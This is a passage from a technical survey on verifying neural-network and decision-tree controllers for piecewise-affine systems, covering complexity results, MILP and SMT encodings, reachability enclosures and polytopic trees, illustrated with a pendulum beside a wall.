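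But a verifier checks a whole box of starting states, and almost none of them are valid codes. A trajectory from an invalid start could reach the target and give the wrong answer. Bournez and colleagues therefore add a fourth coordinate that permanently marks any trajectory that reads an invalid digit. Reachability under repeated application of their networks, which have at most four units per layer, is undecidable when there is no deadline.

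All the constructions in bounded regions need unlimited precision. A counter value of 1,000 is stored as 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, about 10⁻³⁰¹, which is far too small for any sensor to measure. *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability* (Bazille, Bournez and colleagues, 2016) shows that if each step rounds the state down to a fixed grid, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, even without a deadline. A simulated pendulum whose state is two 64-bit numbers has at most 2¹²⁸ states, about 3 × 10³⁸, so it eventually repeats itself, but there are too many states to search them all. Bazille and colleagues left open the case where each step may have any error up to a fixed size, which would be closer to a real machine.

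None of these theorems covers the pendulum. At each step, its angle always changes by 0.01ω and the motor can change its velocity by at most 0.04, so a controller has much less freedom than the constructions require.

### One network, one step

Checking a single run of a ReLU network is decidable but can still be hard. The task is to decide whether some input in a given box produces an output that satisfies given linear conditions. In verification, these conditions usually describe a failure, so any such input is a counterexample. This problem is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, the class of problems for which a short certificate lets a computer confirm a "yes" answer quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

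Katz and colleagues claimed NP-completeness in 2017, in the paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange found gaps in both halves of the proof and repaired them. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues guessed a suitable input and ran the network on it, without showing that an input with a manageable number of digits always exists. Sälzer and Lange guess the activation pattern instead. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is affine, so a linear program can find a suitable input with a manageable number of digits. The PSPACE proof for trees has a similar gap, because it relies on guessing a starting state without bounding its digits. In discrete time this gap is easy to close, because each test compares a constant with one coordinate of the starting state plus the inputs added so far, and only the tightest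 comparisons matter.

The hardness half starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. It gives a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations by "or", and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Give the network one input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each variable, and let it compute

y = Σᵢ |xᵢ − ½| − Σⱼ max(0, 1 − sⱼ),

where sⱼ adds up x for each plain variable in clause j and 1 − x for each negated one. Each absolute value takes two ReLU units, so n variables and m clauses need 2n + m units in one hidden layer. An absolute value is at most ½, and equals ½ only if the input is exactly 0 or 1. For such inputs, the penalty max(0, 1 − sⱼ) is zero if clause j is true and 1 if it is false. The clause "X or Y or not Z", for example, gives max(0, z − x − y), which penalises only x = y = 0, z = 1. So y can reach n/2 exactly when the clauses have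 a solution. The version by Katz and colleagues failed at the step that should force each input close to 0 or 1, because it accepted every value in between.

This reduction needs as many inputs as the formula has variables. The pendulum has two inputs, and a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of N units has only about N²/2 cells, so a computer can solve one linear program per cell. But *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that for deep networks, deciding whether the output can be zero is NP-complete even with a single input and at most four units per layer.

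A closed loop run for many steps is like a deep network, and Bazille and colleagues show the same effect for continuous PWA maps of the unit square. They start from the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers A₁, …, Aₙ add up to B. The digits of one starting coordinate encode which numbers to pick. Each step reads one digit and, if the digit selects it, adds the corresponding number to a total in the other coordinate. With 30 numbers, a box of starting points contains about a billion selections, although each takes only about 30 steps to check. If there were only one starting point, one short simulation would answer the question.

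The deadline's encoding also matters. In unary, a deadline T takes T symbols to write, so the question gets longer in step with the deadline. Binary needs only about log₂ T symbols, so even a short question can set a very large deadline.

| System | Deadline | Question | Difficulty | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with x' = x + u, unbounded space | none | Do all starts meet the specification? | undecidable | Schilling and colleagues |
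| The same | binary | The same | PSPACE-complete | Schilling and colleagues |
| Continuous PWA map, two or more dimensions, bounded space | unary | Does some start reach the target? | NP-complete | Bazille and colleagues |
| The same | unary | Do all starts reach the target? | coNP-complete | Bazille and colleagues |
| Repeated ReLU network, four units per layer | binary | Does some start reach the target? | NEXP-complete | Bournez and colleagues |

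Problems in coNP have short certificates for "no" answers, while those in NP have them for "yes" answers. NEXP allows exponentially long certificates and computations, and is provably larger than NP. For the trees with x' = x + u, the reach-avoid question is in PSPACE because adding constants lengthens the numbers in the state only slightly, but repeated scaling can make the answer depend on exponentially many digits of the starting state.

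### Trapped states do not reveal themselves

One starting state can be simulated in exact arithmetic until it first reaches the goal or breaks a constraint. If the state is safe or unsafe, the simulation eventually stops and proves which it is, but the simulation runs forever if the state is trapped.

For the pendulum with the two-unit controller, even a long simulation may not show whether a start reaches the goal. From θ = −0.1 with ω = 0.05, the angle approaches −0.05, the edge of the goal box, but never reaches it, so the start is trapped. From the same angle, the pendulum enters the box at step 1,077 with ω = 0.050001 and at step 1,764 with ω = 0.050000001. After 1,000 steps all three are still outside, and their angles differ by about a millionth of a radian. No fixed number of steps is enough to distinguish the trapped start from all the safe starts near it.

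For PWA closed loops in general, no procedure can eventually confirm every trapped state. If one existed, we could run it alongside the simulation, and one of the two would always stop, which would decide the question for every start. This would solve the halting problem for the counter machines, which is undecidable, because their starts are safe if the program stops and trapped if it doesn't.

Some states can still be proved to be trapped. It is enough to show that the trajectory returns exactly to an earlier state, or that it enters a region that lies outside the goal, satisfies the constraints, and is mapped into itself by the closed loop. The parallelogram of trapped pendulum states is such a region. Schilling and colleagues use a related test. If a control cycle adds no new states, their analysis extends to all future time. Undecidability means only that no systematic search for proofs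 finds one for every trapped state.

Restricting the dynamics can make the question decidable again. Varonka and Watanabe study Bellman operators, PWA maps used to compute the highest probability of reaching a target in a decision problem with random outcomes. Under their assumptions, every trajectory converges to one fixed point, which linear programming finds in advance. A trajectory eventually stays too close to that point to hit any other target, so the simulation can stop. It is harder to decide whether the trajectory ever lands exactly on the fixed point, and they solve this case completely only in two dimensions. The trapped pendulum start is difficult for a similar reason, since its limit lies exactly on the edge of the goal. If the limit lay clearly inside or outside the goal, a finite simulation and a bound on the rate of convergence would be enough to decide the question.

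### Why many instances are still solvable

If no fast algorithm exists for an NP-complete problem, every algorithm is slow on some instances, but it may be fast on the ones engineers care about. The networks in the proofs encode logical puzzles. Training does not aim to produce such networks, so trained networks may be easier to verify, but this is not guaranteed. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays NP-hard even if all weights and biases are limited to zero, one positive number and one negative number. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that random noise in the parameters cannot be relied on to make hard networks easy to verify.

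Exact neural-network verifiers that use branch and bound take exponential time in the worst case, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains. In practice, the running time depends on how many units can switch on or off within the set being checked. If simple bounds show that all but k units stay on or stay off throughout the set, at most 2ᵏ activation patterns remain, however large the network. For example, with the two-unit pendulum controller, s = θ + 0.1ω is at least 0.05 for every starting state with θ between 0.06 and 0.08 and ω between −0.1 and 0.1. The wall is also out of reach from these states, so they all lie in one cell and a single affine rule gives the next state exactly.

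Trees benefit in the same way when a set of states rarely falls on both sides of a test. In the worst case, the algorithm of Schilling and colleagues splits the starting set into ℓᵏ pieces over k control cycles, where ℓ is the number of leaves. Their quadrotor's tree has 89 leaves, so the worst case after 30 cycles is about 10⁵⁸ pieces, yet they verified the quadrotor on a laptop within minutes.

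## How is a given set of starting states checked?

To check a set I of starting states, a verifier can either search for a trajectory from I that fails or enclose all the trajectories from I in sets that are easy to compute. The search is exact, but it may have to try many combinations of affine pieces. Enclosures take much less computation, but they also contain states that no trajectory visits, so the verifier may fail to prove a true claim.

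### Twenty steps as one optimisation problem

A linear program is the problem of finding values that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, usually while minimising some linear cost. It cannot express z = max(0, y), because the graph of this function has a bend. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP), in which some variables must be whole numbers, can. Suppose that y always lies between l and h, with l < 0 < h. Add a variable d that must be 0 or 1, and require

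z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ y − l(1 − d), z ≤ hd.

When d = 1, the unit is on: the third inequality becomes z ≤ y, so z = y, and z ≥ 0 then requires y ≥ 0. When d = 0, the unit is off: the fourth inequality becomes z ≤ 0, so z = 0, and z ≥ y then requires y ≤ 0. For the two-unit pendulum controller, the limits on angle and velocity keep s between −0.22 and 0.22, so l = −0.22 and h = 0.22 work for both units. A unit whose input cannot change sign needs no binary variable.

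Any valid l and h give the same answer, but loose bounds slow the solver down. The solver starts by letting d take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the MILP into a linear program. The permitted pairs (y, z) fill the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (h, h). With l = −1 and h = 1, z can be as large as 0.5 at y = 0, where it should be 0. With l = −100 and h = 100, z can be as large as 50. The solver then fixes the binary variables one at a time and solves a linear program after each choice. If that program has no solution, the solver discards every combination that contains the choices made so far. Tighter bounds shrink the triangle, which lets the solver discard combinations earlier.

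Plant modes get binary variables too. Give mode i a variable μᵢ, require all the μᵢ to add up to 1, and write the inequalities of the mode's polytope as

Hᵢx ≤ hᵢ + M(1 − μᵢ),

where M is a large constant. If μᵢ = 1, the state must lie in the polytope. If μᵢ = 0, the inequality is too weak to exclude anything. The same trick ties the update rule x' = Aᵢx + Bᵢu + cᵢ to its mode. A decision tree needs one such variable per leaf, which switches on the tests along the path to that leaf. MILPs have no strict inequalities, so the test x_i > t becomes x_i ≥ t, and a state exactly on the border may take either branch. The pendulum's wall needs only one binary variable, because its two modes amount to the ReLU unit max(0, θ − 0.1).

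To cover T steps, the verifier copies all these constraints T times and makes the state that leaves one copy the state that enters the next. Every copy uses the same weights but needs its own binary variables, since a unit can be on at one step and off at the next. A network with 60 units over 20 steps therefore needs 1,200 binary variables, and the wall adds another 20. These have 2¹²²⁰ combinations, about 10³⁶⁷, so whether the check is practical depends on how many the solver can rule out without trying each one. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) describes earlier work by Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues that wrote neural agents and their dynamics as one large MILP in this way. The method requires dynamics that linear constraints can define, and PWA plants meet this requirement without approximation.

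### Searching for a failing trajectory

The solver receives the negation of the claim. Suppose the claim is that every trajectory from I enters the goal set G by step T without first touching the forbidden set A, and that G and A do not overlap. A trajectory that starts in I refutes the claim if

(a) x₀, …, x_T all lie outside G, or

(b) for some k ≤ T, x_k lies in A and all earlier states lie outside G.

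Case (a) requires one MILP, and case (b) requires one for each k from 0 to T. If none has a solution, no trajectory fails, so the claim is proved. If one has a solution, its x₀ is a counterexample, and an engineer can simulate the trajectory from it to see what goes wrong.

The pendulum is outside its goal box G if θ ≤ −0.05, θ ≥ 0.05, ω ≤ −0.5 or ω ≥ 0.5. Encoding this choice takes four more binary variables per state, at least one of which must be 1, so case (a) with T = 20 needs 84 of them. The edge of the box counts as outside here, so the solver may report a trajectory that only touches the edge. Such a false alarm does not make a proof wrong. In case (b), it is enough to look for the first step at which the pendulum breaks its limits. All earlier states are then within the limits, so the bounds of ±0.22 on s stay valid for them.

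Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) split the same job between two programs. A logical program chooses "on" or "off" for every unit and a mode for every step, without checking the arithmetic. An arithmetic program checks whether any state satisfies the linear inequalities that follow from these choices. For the two-unit controller, choosing "on" for both units at the same step requires s > 0 and −s > 0, which is impossible. The arithmetic program returns this pair as a conflict, and the logical program never tries it again at that step. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the claim is proved; if it returns "satisfiable", it also gives a counterexample. One such solver, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to ReLU units.

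Julian and Kochenderfer measured how much time this exactness can take. Their test problem was the mountain car, which is too weak to drive straight up a hill and has to rock back and forth to gain speed. A ReLU network with five hidden layers of 30 units chose whether to push left, push right or coast. They divided the two-dimensional state space into 341,523 cells and asked which actions the network could choose in each. Reluplex took 57,360 seconds, almost 16 hours, on a single processor. ReluVal, which encloses the network's outputs in intervals and splits the cell when they are too wide, took 73 seconds. Testing 100 random states in each cell took 173 seconds and missed an action in one cell.

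Reluplex also reported three actions that the network chooses only just outside the cells being checked. They disappeared when Julian and Kochenderfer reduced the solver's numerical tolerance. A method that is exact in theory can therefore give slightly wrong answers in floating-point arithmetic. These errors were harmless because an extra action only makes the analysis more conservative.

Reluplex is also slow on problems other than the mountain car. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) describes SMT-based methods as complete but often computationally demanding for networks of realistic size, and enclosure-based methods as scalable but incomplete. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* attributes the poor scaling of SMT and MILP methods largely to their limited use of graphics processors, which can carry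 out thousands of similar calculations at once.

### Enclosing all trajectories

Let R_t be the set of states reachable from I in exactly t steps. Then R₀ = I, and applying the closed loop f to every state in R_t gives R_{t+1}. Forward over-approximation replaces these sets with larger ones of a simpler shape, E₀, E₁, …, where E₀ contains I and each E_{t+1} contains f(E_t).

*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) proves by induction that this is sound. If E_t contains R_t, then f(E_t) contains f(R_t) = R_{t+1}, so E_{t+1} contains it too. If no E_t meets the forbidden set and the last one lies inside the goal, the claim is proved. Otherwise the answer is "unknown", since the failure may be a false alarm.

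The shape of the enclosures determines how far they exceed the true sets. *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* (Xiang, Tran and colleagues, 2018) avoids any excess inside the network by keeping a union of polytopes. For each on-off pattern of a layer's units, the method restricts the incoming polytope to the inputs that produce that pattern and applies the pattern's affine rule to the result. (The formula in the paper's theorem omits the matrix that sets the outputs of off units to zero, but the proof includes it.) The algorithm goes through all 2ⁿ patterns of a layer with n units. For 30 units, that is more than a billion patterns for each incoming polytope, but if the inputs are two-dimensional, at most 466 of those patterns can occur over a region with nonzero area. Hybrid zonotopes, which attach binary variables to a zonotope, can store such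 a union as a single object.

In the piecewise-linear plants of Xiang and colleagues, a switching signal sets the mode at each time step, whereas the mode of the PWA systems here depends on where the state lies. If the signal is known in advance, each step has only one mode, so the verifier never has to cut a polytope at a mode boundary.

### Losing the link between state and action

The next state depends on the state and the input together, so even an exact set of controller outputs is not enough for a closed loop. For example, the starting box with θ between 0.06 and 0.08 and ω between −0.1 and 0.1 lies entirely in the cell where the two-unit controller gives u = −15θ − 1.5ω, so the torque ranges from −1.35 to −0.75.

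Suppose that the verifier now forgets which state produces which torque. The plant's rule is ω' = 0.1θ + ω + 0.01u, and the largest value it can give is

0.1 × 0.08 + 0.1 + 0.01 × (−0.75) = 0.1005.

This combines the state (0.08, 0.1) with the weakest torque, which the controller applies only at (0.06, −0.1). At (0.08, 0.1) it applies the strongest. Substituting the controller into the plant first gives ω' = −0.05θ + 0.985ω, whose largest value on the box is −0.05 × 0.06 + 0.985 × 0.1 = 0.0955. The smallest value is −0.1025 in this joint analysis and −0.1075 in the separate one. The range of velocities actually shrinks from a width of 0.2 to 0.198, but in the separate analysis it grows to 0.208 because that calculation does not capture the controller's damping.

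The error grows because each step starts from the enclosure that the last one produced. By step 17, the difference is large:

| Method | Angle at step 17 | Velocity at step 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop rule, exact image of the box | 0.041 to 0.090 | −0.131 to 0.027 |
| Closed-loop rule, new box at every step | 0.040 to 0.092 | −0.143 to 0.039 |
| Controller and plant separately, new box at every step | 0.031 to 0.101 | −0.275 to 0.171 |

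In the last row, the box extends past the wall at 0.1, although no trajectory comes within 0.01 of the wall. From then on, the verifier also has to follow the contact mode for states that never occur.

The middle row shows a second source of error, called the wrapping effect. After one step, the true set is a slightly slanted parallelogram. Drawing an upright box around it adds unreachable states in the corners, and the next step propagates them along with the real ones.

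A zonotope avoids this. It consists of all points c + Gξ, where c is the centre, G is the generator matrix and every entry of ξ lies between −1 and 1. The starting box has centre (0.07, 0) and a diagonal G with entries 0.01 and 0.1. An affine rule x' = Mx + k turns c into Mc + k and G into MG. This calculation is exact, so a zonotope gives the first row of the table using two matrix products per step.

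### Linear bounds that keep the link

A zonotope stays exact only while the whole set lies in one cell. When the set crosses a border, some unit is on for part of it and off for the rest, and the image bends. The verifier can then enclose the unit between two straight lines:

αy ≤ max(0, y) ≤ h(y − l)/(h − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line is the top edge of the triangle that a MILP solver obtains when it lets d vary freely. Suppose, for instance, that s = θ + 0.1ω lies between −0.02 and 0.06 on the current set. Applying these lines to both units of the pendulum's controller, with α = 0 for the lower bound and α = 1 for the upper, gives

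−11.25s − 0.225 ≤ u ≤ −17.5s + 0.15.

An interval would give only the range of u, from −0.9 to 0.2. Both lines fall as s rises, so they keep the fact that the torque pushes harder against the pendulum the further it leans towards the wall.

In *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Everett, Habibi and How (2021) use such lines for plants that are linear at each step, with bounded errors in measurement and motion. To find the upper limit of, say, the next velocity, they take whichever line for u makes it larger, substitute that line into the plant's rule, and maximise the resulting affine function over the current set. This is a linear program, and they solve one for each side of the next enclosure. They criticise earlier methods that let the controller apply its extreme outputs at every state, as in the last row of the table. They report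 that their method takes half the time of one based on semidefinite programs and produces enclosures with a tenth of the excess. Linear programs alone give looser enclosures than semidefinite programs but are faster to solve, and the tighter result comes from using the time saved to split the starting set.

The verifier α,β-CROWN applies the idea to the controller and plant together by treating the closed loop as a graph of elementary operations, such as additions, products and ReLU units. The pendulum's wall is another unit in this graph. The verifier works backwards from the output, replacing each operation with its linear bounds until only the starting state remains. To get a lower bound on the result, it uses a unit's lower linear bound where the unit's output has a positive coefficient, and the upper one where the coefficient is negative. The calculation takes about as long as computing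 a gradient when training the network.

It can also run backwards through several time steps. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (Shen and Chou, 2026) compares this with its own tool, DiffReach, which encloses one step at a time. The test used a randomly initialised network with three hidden layers of 96 units to predict the system's next state. Bounding ten steps jointly gave slightly tighter sets than DiffReach but took about 100 times as long.

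### Splitting the starting set

If the bounds are too loose to decide, the verifier can divide the starting set into parts, a method called branch and bound. The bounds are tighter on a smaller part because fewer units change between on and off, and the lines around those that still do are closer together. The simplest rule halves the longest side of a box. The α,β-CROWN tutorial says it is better in most cases to halve the side with the largest product of its length and its coefficient in the linear bound, since that coordinate contributes most to the uncertainty. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of parts simultaneously. Before splitting, α,β-CROWN usually searches for a counterexample by following gradients from many starting points, which quickly disproves many false claims.

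Splitting also helps when trajectories reach the goal at different times. Everett and colleagues require the whole enclosure to lie in the goal at the final step. The crude controller u = −10θ fails this test for the starts at θ = −0.12 with ω between 0.1 and 0.5, because their trajectories are never all in the goal box at the same time. Splitting the starts at ω = 0.22 solves the problem, because the faster group is entirely inside the box at step 33 and the slower group at step 75.

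Julian and Kochenderfer went further and divided the mountain car's entire state space into cells. They treated the network and the car separately, assuming that the network could choose any of a cell's possible actions at any state in it. This loses little precision here, because ReluVal found 344,127 possible actions across 341,523 cells, so at most 2,604 cells have more than one. They then repeatedly replaced each cell with all the cells it could reach, and showed that the car reaches the top of the hill from every starting state. The proof still held with a disturbance of up to a quarter of the car's full push at every step.

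Slow motion caused the most trouble. If the car can move from one state in a cell to another in the same cell, the analysis allows it to stay there forever, so Julian and Kochenderfer divided such cells until none could be its own successor. Most of the extra cells lie where the velocity is near zero. This refinement would never end for the two-unit pendulum controller, because the cell containing the trapped state (−0.1, 0) is its own successor however small it becomes.

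The number of parts grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Halving every side of a box gives 4 parts with two variables, 4,096 with twelve and about 5 × 10²¹ with 72. When there are many variables, the verifier can therefore split the box along only the few that matter most. If the controller is a decision tree, its tests show where to split.

### How large a system can a verifier handle?

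Shen and Chou studied six quadrotors that together have 72 state variables and 18 inputs, with spring-like forces coupling them to the centre of the swarm. DiffReach took 0.20 seconds on one graphics card to enclose their motion over 100 steps of 0.02 seconds each. A single quadrotor with 12 state variables took 0.14 seconds. In the position coordinates, the enclosures were on average 1.37 times as large as the region that 100,000 simulated trajectories covered. Simulations cover less than the true set, so the true excess is smaller. But the excess multiplies across coordinates, so a box that is 1.37 times as wide as necessary in all 18 position coordinates has almost 300 times the necessary volume.

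Enclosures were looser for a robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables. Over 100 steps, the simulated positions of the arm's tip spanned 0.63 units vertically, while the enclosure spanned 1.23. Splitting the starting set into 512 parts reduced the enclosure's span to 0.90 and raised the running time from 0.05 to 0.39 seconds.

Long time horizons are still harder to handle than high dimensions. When Shen and Chou extended the horizon for a quadrotor with a neural controller to five times its original length, 42 per cent of the enclosures became infinitely large. Splitting the roll, pitch and yaw angles reduced this to 24 per cent. Among the enclosures that stayed finite, the median volume fell from 18.6 to 6.2 times that of the simulated region.

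The following table lists some of these results alongside those for Vincent and Schwager's runway aircraft. The tasks differ, so the times are not a ranking.

| System | State variables | Task | Time | PWA closed loop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car (Julian and Kochenderfer) | 2 | find the network's possible actions in 341,523 cells | 73 seconds | no |
| Robot arm (Shen and Chou) | 40 | enclose 100 steps, 512 parts | 0.39 seconds | no |
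| Six quadrotors (Shen and Chou) | 72 | enclose 100 steps | 0.20 seconds | no |
| Aircraft steered by camera (Vincent and Schwager) | 2 | list all 93,298 affine cells | 44 hours | yes |

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition for verifying continuous and hybrid systems, compares tools on the same problems and has a category for plants with neural controllers. The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) describes the 2025 edition, in which five tools worked on 12 benchmarks and computation times improved only slightly from the previous year. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of the latest edition, which again covers feedforward networks used as feedback controllers.

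VNN-COMP, a competition for neural-network verifiers, now includes control problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists results for a benchmark on adaptive cruise control, in which a car keeps its distance from the one ahead. The benchmark is nonlinear, so it is not PWA. α,β-CROWN proved 34 instances and found counterexamples for 16, which the organisers count as 100 per cent solved. NNV, an older tool, proved 18 and refuted one. Two other tools, Vibecheck and PyRAT, each proved 32 and refuted 17. If the benchmark has only 50 instances, α,β-CROWN must have proved at least one that these two refuted. The organisers gave no penalties for wrong answers, so the disagreement may come from a borderline case within numerical tolerance, like the three extra actions from Reluplex.

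Results for smooth plants such as quadrotors do not carry over directly to PWA plants with stiff contacts. A PWA plant is easier to enclose within one mode, because its affine rule adds no error of its own, but it can be much harder to enclose at a mode boundary. Suppose an enclosure of the pendulum has angles between 0.09 and 0.11. The upper line around the wall's unit max(0, θ − 0.1) is then 0.005 too high at θ = 0.1. The wall multiplies this error by 10, so a single step of 0.01 seconds adds 0.05 to the uncertainty in velocity, which is a twentieth of the permitted speed. Cutting the enclosure at θ = 0.1 removes the error but leaves two sets to follow, and each may need cutting again at the next contact.

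## How do polytopic trees find the safe and unsafe starting states?

A polytopic tree is a collection of polytopes in which the closed loop maps each polytope into another one, its parent, until the state reaches the root. Sadraddini and colleagues grow one tree of safe states, whose root is the goal, and one of unsafe states, whose root is the region outside the limits. Their algorithm needs no starting set, unlike the methods of the previous section, and it produces a map of safe and unsafe starting states.

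### One branch at a time

At first, the safe tree contains only the goal, and the unsafe tree is empty. Each iteration tries to add a branch to one of them:

1. Draw random permitted states until one lies in neither tree.
2. Simulate the closed loop from this state, and compute the affine cell of every state on the trajectory.
3. Stop when the trajectory enters the goal or a polytope of either tree, when it leaves the limits, or after a maximum number of steps.
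4. Widen the trajectory into a chain of polytopes, one around each state, by solving a linear program.
5. Attach the chain to the tree that the trajectory reached.

If the trajectory reaches the step limit, the algorithm drops it and leaves its starting state unlabelled on the map, although Sadraddini and colleagues assume that such a state is trapped.

Branches get shorter as the trees grow, because trajectories reach labelled polytopes sooner. But sampling gets slower. Once 99 per cent of the permitted states have a label, the algorithm needs a hundred draws on average to find an unlabelled one, and it has to check each draw against the polytopes found so far. Most of the remaining states may then be trapped. With the two-unit pendulum controller, about 1 per cent of the permitted states are trapped on the side away from the wall. Each time the algorithm draws one of these, it has to run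 a full-length simulation that adds nothing to the map.

Each step takes a whole polytope into its parent, so all states in one polytope reach the root after the same number of steps. A single safe polytope therefore satisfies the stricter order of quantifiers, where all states must be in the goal at the same time. Arrival times differ between polytopes, so the safe region as a whole satisfies only the weaker order, where each state may reach the goal at a different time.

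### Widening a trajectory

Let x₀, …, x_T be the simulated trajectory, and let x' = M_t x + k_t be the rule in the cell C_t that contains x_t. Each polytope P_t in the chain is a zonotope with centre c_t and generator matrix G_t. The program is

maximise the trace of G₀, subject to

c₀ = x₀, c_{t+1} = M_t c_t + k_t, G_{t+1} = M_t G_t,

P_t ⊆ C_t for t = 0, …, T − 1, and P_T ⊆ target.

The trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries, is used in place of the volume because the volume is harder to maximise. The target is the goal, the tree polytope that the trajectory entered, or the region beyond the limit that the trajectory broke. Each polytope has to stay inside one cell because a polytope that crosses a border usually maps to several polytopes, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The simulation has already determined the cells, so the program needs no binary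 variables.

The program printed in the paper differs from the paper's explanation in two places. First, it minimises the trace, although the aim is a large polytope. If the diagonal entries must also be non-negative, a restriction the paper calls harmless, the minimum is zero, and G₀ = 0 shrinks every polytope to a point. Without that restriction, minimising works as well as maximising, because G₀ and −G₀ describe the same zonotope. Second, the program fixes c₀ = x₀, although the text says the chain can shift around the simulated trajectory. The affine rules then determine all the later centres, so the chain cannot shift.

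The containment constraints are linear. A zonotope with centre c and generator columns g₁, g₂, … satisfies the inequality a·x ≤ β everywhere if and only if

a·c + |a·g₁| + |a·g₂| + … ≤ β,

and a linear program can express each absolute value with extra variables. Sadraddini and Tedrake (2019), in *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems*, give a version for any pair of polytopes described by inequalities. It uses one non-negative multiplier for each pairing of an inequality of the outer polytope with one of the inner. A cell of the pendulum with the two-unit controller has seven inequalities: four for the limits, one for the wall and two for the units. The unit square from which P_t is built has four sides, so the encoding needs 28 multipliers per step. The size of the whole program grows linearly with the length of the trajectory and quadratically with the number of state variables.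 Each extra ReLU unit, or each extra level of a tree, adds one inequality per step.

A target taken from an existing tree is a zonotope, and converting it to inequalities can take a great deal of computation in high dimensions. The same paper therefore gives a linear test that works directly with the two generator matrices. The test is exact if the columns of the target's matrix are linearly independent. Otherwise it may miss a containment that holds, which reduces coverage but can't produce a wrong label.

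### A chain for a falling pendulum

From (−0.1, −0.5), the pendulum with the two-unit controller follows θ' = θ + 0.01ω and ω' = 0.99ω. It is at θ = −0.1197 at step 4 and at −0.1245 at step 5, so T = 5 and the target is θ ≤ −0.12. Take a diagonal generator matrix G₀ = diag(a, b), which makes P₀ an upright box extending by a in angle and by b in velocity on either side of the start. After four steps, the generator matrix has rows (a, 0.0394b) and (0, 0.9606b), so the angles in P₄ extend by a + 0.0394b on either side of −0.1197. The limit is only 0.0003 away, and P₄ has to stay inside it because Sadraddini and colleagues define the cells as pieces of the permitted set. This gives

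a + 0.0394b ≤ 0.0003.

The other constraints are looser. The trace weights a and b equally, but b uses much less of the allowance, so maximising a + b gives a = 0 and b = 0.0076. P₀ is then a vertical line segment, so the iteration adds no area to the map.

Allowing off-diagonal entries in G₀ doesn't help, because with all four entries free the optimum is a slanted segment from (−0.12, 0) to (−0.08, −1), which also has no area.

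The cells do not have to end at the limits. If P₄ extends past the limit, the states beyond it are still unsafe because they have failed one step earlier. Without the cut, the tightest constraint is that all of P₅ must lie beyond the limit, which gives a + 0.0490b ≤ 0.0045. This bound is fifteen times looser, but maximising a + b still gives a = 0. The table below compares several ways of choosing P₀.

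| Choice of P₀ | a | b | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| largest a + b | 0 | 0.0076 | 0 |
| largest copy of the box of permitted states, scaled down | 0.00022 | 0.0019 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| largest area | 0.00015 | 0.0038 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| largest area, centre free, start still inside | 0.0012 | 0.025 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| largest area, centre fixed, cells not cut at the limits | 0.0023 | 0.046 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

Moving the centre of the box increases the box's area more than fiftyfold. The start then sits near a corner, and the rest of the box extends away from the limit. Even the largest box in the table covers less than a thousandth of the permitted states, which have a total area of 0.48.

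### Earlier trees that design controllers

The verification algorithm builds on methods for designing controllers. In *LQR-Trees* (2009), Tedrake, Manchester and colleagues grew a tree backwards from a goal for systems with smooth dynamics. To add a branch, they planned a trajectory from a random state to the tree and designed a linear feedback controller to keep the system near that trajectory. They then computed a funnel, a region around the trajectory from which the controller brings the system to the tree. They used sum-of-squares programming, a kind of convex optimisation that certifies polynomial inequalities, to prove that the funnels work. For a pendulum swinging up with a weak motor, 13 branches covered all 1,000 random test states, while a comparable tree of single trajectories had needed 5,600 nodes.

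In 2018, Sadraddini and Tedrake extended the idea to PWA systems, using one MILP to choose the modes, inputs and polytopes together. On the pendulum beside the wall, their method found a large set of controllable states at high angles and velocities in 60 iterations. Marcucci and colleagues had missed these states because their controller had a horizon of only ten steps. Verification is easier than design because the controller is already fixed, so a simulation can replace the search over modes.

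In the 2018 paper, Sadraddini and Tedrake warn that maximising the trace can give polytopes with no volume, and they list several remedies. One is to make G₀ triangular and keep its diagonal entries above a small positive number. In the falling-pendulum example, requiring a ≥ 0.0001 would leave b = 0.005. Another remedy is to reject a very small polytope and solve again with a different objective. They also move the first centre away from the sampled state by a random amount, which the program printed in 2019 does not allow.

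### Can a label be wrong?

Sadraddini and colleagues give a correctness theorem that every state in the safe tree reaches the goal in finite time, and every state in the unsafe tree leaves the limits in finite time. The argument is by induction along the tree. A state in P_t lies in C_t, so the rule used in the program is the one that actually applies, and it takes the state into P_{t+1}. Repeating this step leads to the target, whose states already have the right label. A safe chain also stays within the limits on the way because its cells lie within them.

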